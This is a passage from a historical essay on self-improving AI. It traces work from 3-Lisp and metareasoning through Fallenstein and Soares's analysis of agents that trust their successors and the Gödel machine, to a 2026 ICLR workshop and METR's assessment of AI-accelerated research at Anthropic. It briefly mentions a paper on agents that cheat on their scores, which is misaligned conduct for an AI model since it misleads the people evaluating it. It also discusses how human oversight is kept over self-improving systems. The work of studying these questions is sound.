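Researchers did take up the questions that Smith and Weyhrauch raised in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but they worked on parts that did not involve self-improvement. Jim des Rivières followed two of these directions after 3-Lisp. He worked first on theories of knowledge, in which the reasoner never changes its rules, and then on the metaobject protocol, in which a programmer decides what to change.

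In the late 1980s Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell, Eric Wefald and others studied how a program should divide its computing time. They treated each computation as an action with benefits and drawbacks. Suppose ten more seconds of search give a chess program a 5% chance of finding a move worth 40 points more than its present choice, and the lost time is worth 3 points. The search is worth 2 points on average, less than the time it uses, so the program should stop and play. Doyle's circuit-repair program faced a less precise form of this question when it had to decide whether to run another simulation. But the calculation covers only the next few seconds of computing and does not change the program's methods.

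These moves fit the dates well, since they fill most of the gap between 3-Lisp and the end of the 1980s. They do not explain why so few people stayed with the original question or why newcomers did not take it up. Smith's own turn from the ambitious Mantiq to Lisp suggests that the question was hard. Later languages developed the simpler part of the problem, which he had worked out in Lisp.

### An agent outside its own world

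Fallenstein and Soares say the usual model of an agent hides a difficulty. They write that in most formal models of general intelligence, the agent interacts with an environment but is not part of it. They compare this to Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world, and credit the comparison to Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who proposed an alternative model in 2012. The best-known of the usual models is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly. AIXI assumes that its future versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility.

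A small calculation shows what this assumption conceals. Let o′ be the agent's next observation, P(o′) its probability, and EU′(o′, a′) the expected utility of responding with action a′. In the usual model, an agent values its present action at

Σ P(o′) · max EU′(o′, a′),

where "max" selects the best response a′ to each observation. If the agent is part of the world, its present action may replace it with a successor that follows some policy π′. The value is then

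Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

In the earlier example of the reservoir above a town, rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow, and the right response to either is worth 10 points. The first formula gives 10 for every successor, so an agent that uses it never has to check whether its successor is any good. The second gives 10 for a good successor but only 5 for one that handles dry weather correctly and earns nothing in rain.

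Fallenstein and Soares add a term for the chance that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, for example because something outside the machine interferes with its internal operations. If a breakdown has a probability of 2% and a value of zero, the good successor's value falls from 10 to 9.8.

The usual model leaves out the successor, but this explains at most why the people who worked with the model overlooked the question for a decade or two. The model became the standard textbook picture of an agent only in the 1990s, so it cannot account for the lack of a theory before then. Other models also existed. Von Neumann's automaton floated among the same parts that it was made of, and Schmidhuber's machine of 2003, nine years before Orseau and Ring's proposal, stores its own program in the state that its hardware axioms describe.

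### Who wanted a guarantee

Fear of runaway self-improvement gave some researchers a reason to want proof. Fallenstein and Soares aim for a system that is, in the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's phrase, "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". In their design, the default action can be to do nothing, which is unlikely to destroy the world, and an untrusted component suggests alternatives intended to do some good.

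Between 2013 and 2016, most of the results on trusting successors came from MIRI and a few people who worked with it. This supports the view that worry about self-improving AI created the demand for guarantees, and that a small group met that demand at first. Weaver, a university mathematician, was an exception.

Schmidhuber had a different motive for his 2003 theorem. He wrote that he wanted to "eliminate the restrictive need for human effort in the most general way possible". People had to invent better algorithms and prove that they were useful, and he wanted a machine to do both. He intended his proofs to make self-improvement optimal and did not present them as protection against a machine out of control.

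Worry alone cannot explain the timing either. In 1966 Minsky asked whether people would keep control, but nearly forty years passed before anyone produced a comparable formal analysis. By 2013, MIRI could employ people to work on the problem full time. So few people were involved that the exact dates may be partly an accident. If Schmidhuber, or three or four researchers at MIRI, had chosen other problems, the table might have another ten-year gap.

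### Whether the later authors cited the earlier ones

If the field had forgotten its earlier work, later papers should cite little of it. Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 paper fits that pattern. Its thirteen references include Löb, Hutter, Schmidhuber, Orseau and Ring, and earlier work from their own institute. It does not cite Smith, Weyhrauch, Perlis, des Rivières and Levesque, or Smullyan, although Smullyan had shown in 1986 what Löb's theorem implies for a reasoner that trusts itself.

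Schmidhuber cites Gödel for self-reference, Turing for the model of a computer, and Levin and Hutter for methods of search. Ren and colleagues' much later survey traces the history of symbolic self-modification from von Neumann and Myhill to Lenat, without mentioning FOL, 3-Lisp or the logics of self-belief. At least one of the main participants apparently does not count those systems among the ancestors of his own.

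A missing citation does not prove that a writer didn't know the earlier work. Fallenstein and Soares were short of space and needed Löb's theorem, which they cite directly. Steunebrink's joke that his system was a "reflective bungalow" only works for someone who knows about Smith's tower. One conference paper is also a small sample, and the break would look complete only if the full reference lists of *Gödel Machines*, *Tiling Agents* and Weaver's paper lacked the same names.

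### A workshop on recursive self-improvement

By 2026 the subject had moved from a few specialists to one of the main machine learning conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April. The programme included Kirsch's *Invited Talk 1* (2026). The online magazine Foom called the workshop a first formal one on the subject and reported that the organisers expected more than 500 people. ICLR had hosted a closely related workshop the year before, Setlur, Kang and colleagues' *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision*, so the 2026 workshop was the first mainly in its explicit focus on recursion.

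In the abstract published by ICLR, the organisers used the term broadly to include language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts or code, research systems that schedule further training, and robots that adjust their controllers. Many such systems improve at a task without becoming better at improving themselves. The workshop's slogan included the words "Prove the gains", but the organisers asked for evaluations and benchmarks in their call for papers, so they mainly meant experimental proof.

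ICLR's *Accepted Papers* gives a total of 110 papers. Judging by the listed titles, most present methods for training or running current models, or test those models. A few seem to be theoretical, such as one on self-improvement through progressively harder tasks, and one is about agents that cheat on their scores. None of the listed titles mentions Löb's theorem or provability. Titles are only a rough guide to contents, but these suggest that the line of work that began with proofs in 2003 has continued mostly as engineering. The two are linked partly through Schmidhuber, who was on the workshop's committee and whose page on the Gödel machine was on its reading list.

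David Krueger, of the University of Montreal and the Mila institute, told Foom that it was "unconscionable" for researchers to treat the subject like an obscure mathematical problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the workshop's organisers, agreed that they could make the emphasis on safety clearer, and added that the field was at an early stage and they wanted to encourage a wide range of methods. The demand for guarantees that drove MIRI's work therefore persists, but it did not set the workshop's agenda.

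### What the laboratories report

AI companies now also report how much their models contribute to building the next ones. In June 2026 Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot measure this contribution and that doing so requires evidence from inside the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the most quoted figure, but also that human review became the bottleneck as Anthropic's model Claude wrote more of the code. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time, a model that reduces that time to zero makes the engineer only twice as fast, however much code it produces.

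In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of automation in its research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Claude "led" about 26% of the measured work in August. The share in February was less than 1%. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The scale runs from level 0, where no AI is involved, to level 5, where AI works entirely on its own. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise. None of the measured work reached level 5.

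For the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels. Anthropic was therefore reporting its own use of a product it sells, using ratings made by that product. Ratings that were slightly too generous at the border between levels 3 and 4 could change the 26% considerably, because more than 90% of the work was already at the level of collaboration or above. The index also measures how much of the work AI does, which may not match how much faster the work goes.

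Outside researchers have since tried to measure the speed. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and published its results on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that estimate is right, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

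Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and he promised a report with the company's own analysis.

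Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study and writes in her own name, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this is compatible with overall progress only twice as fast. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to contribute half, and computing power grows at the same rate as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that doubling overall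 progress takes about ten times as much labour, with wide uncertainty.

Her figure is close to what the employees reported, but this is weak confirmation. Self-reports of productivity are unreliable, and modest changes to her assumptions would give an answer of four or twenty.

Whether Anthropic has passed its own warning threshold is also disputed. Its policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks the company has already reached this point, and quotes its statement in a filing for a share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed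 the company's early warning threshold.

METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Human researchers still decide what goes into the next model and whether it is good enough to use. The Gödel machine and the agent at the reservoir have to make those decisions themselves, but no laboratory has yet reported handing them over completely to an AI.
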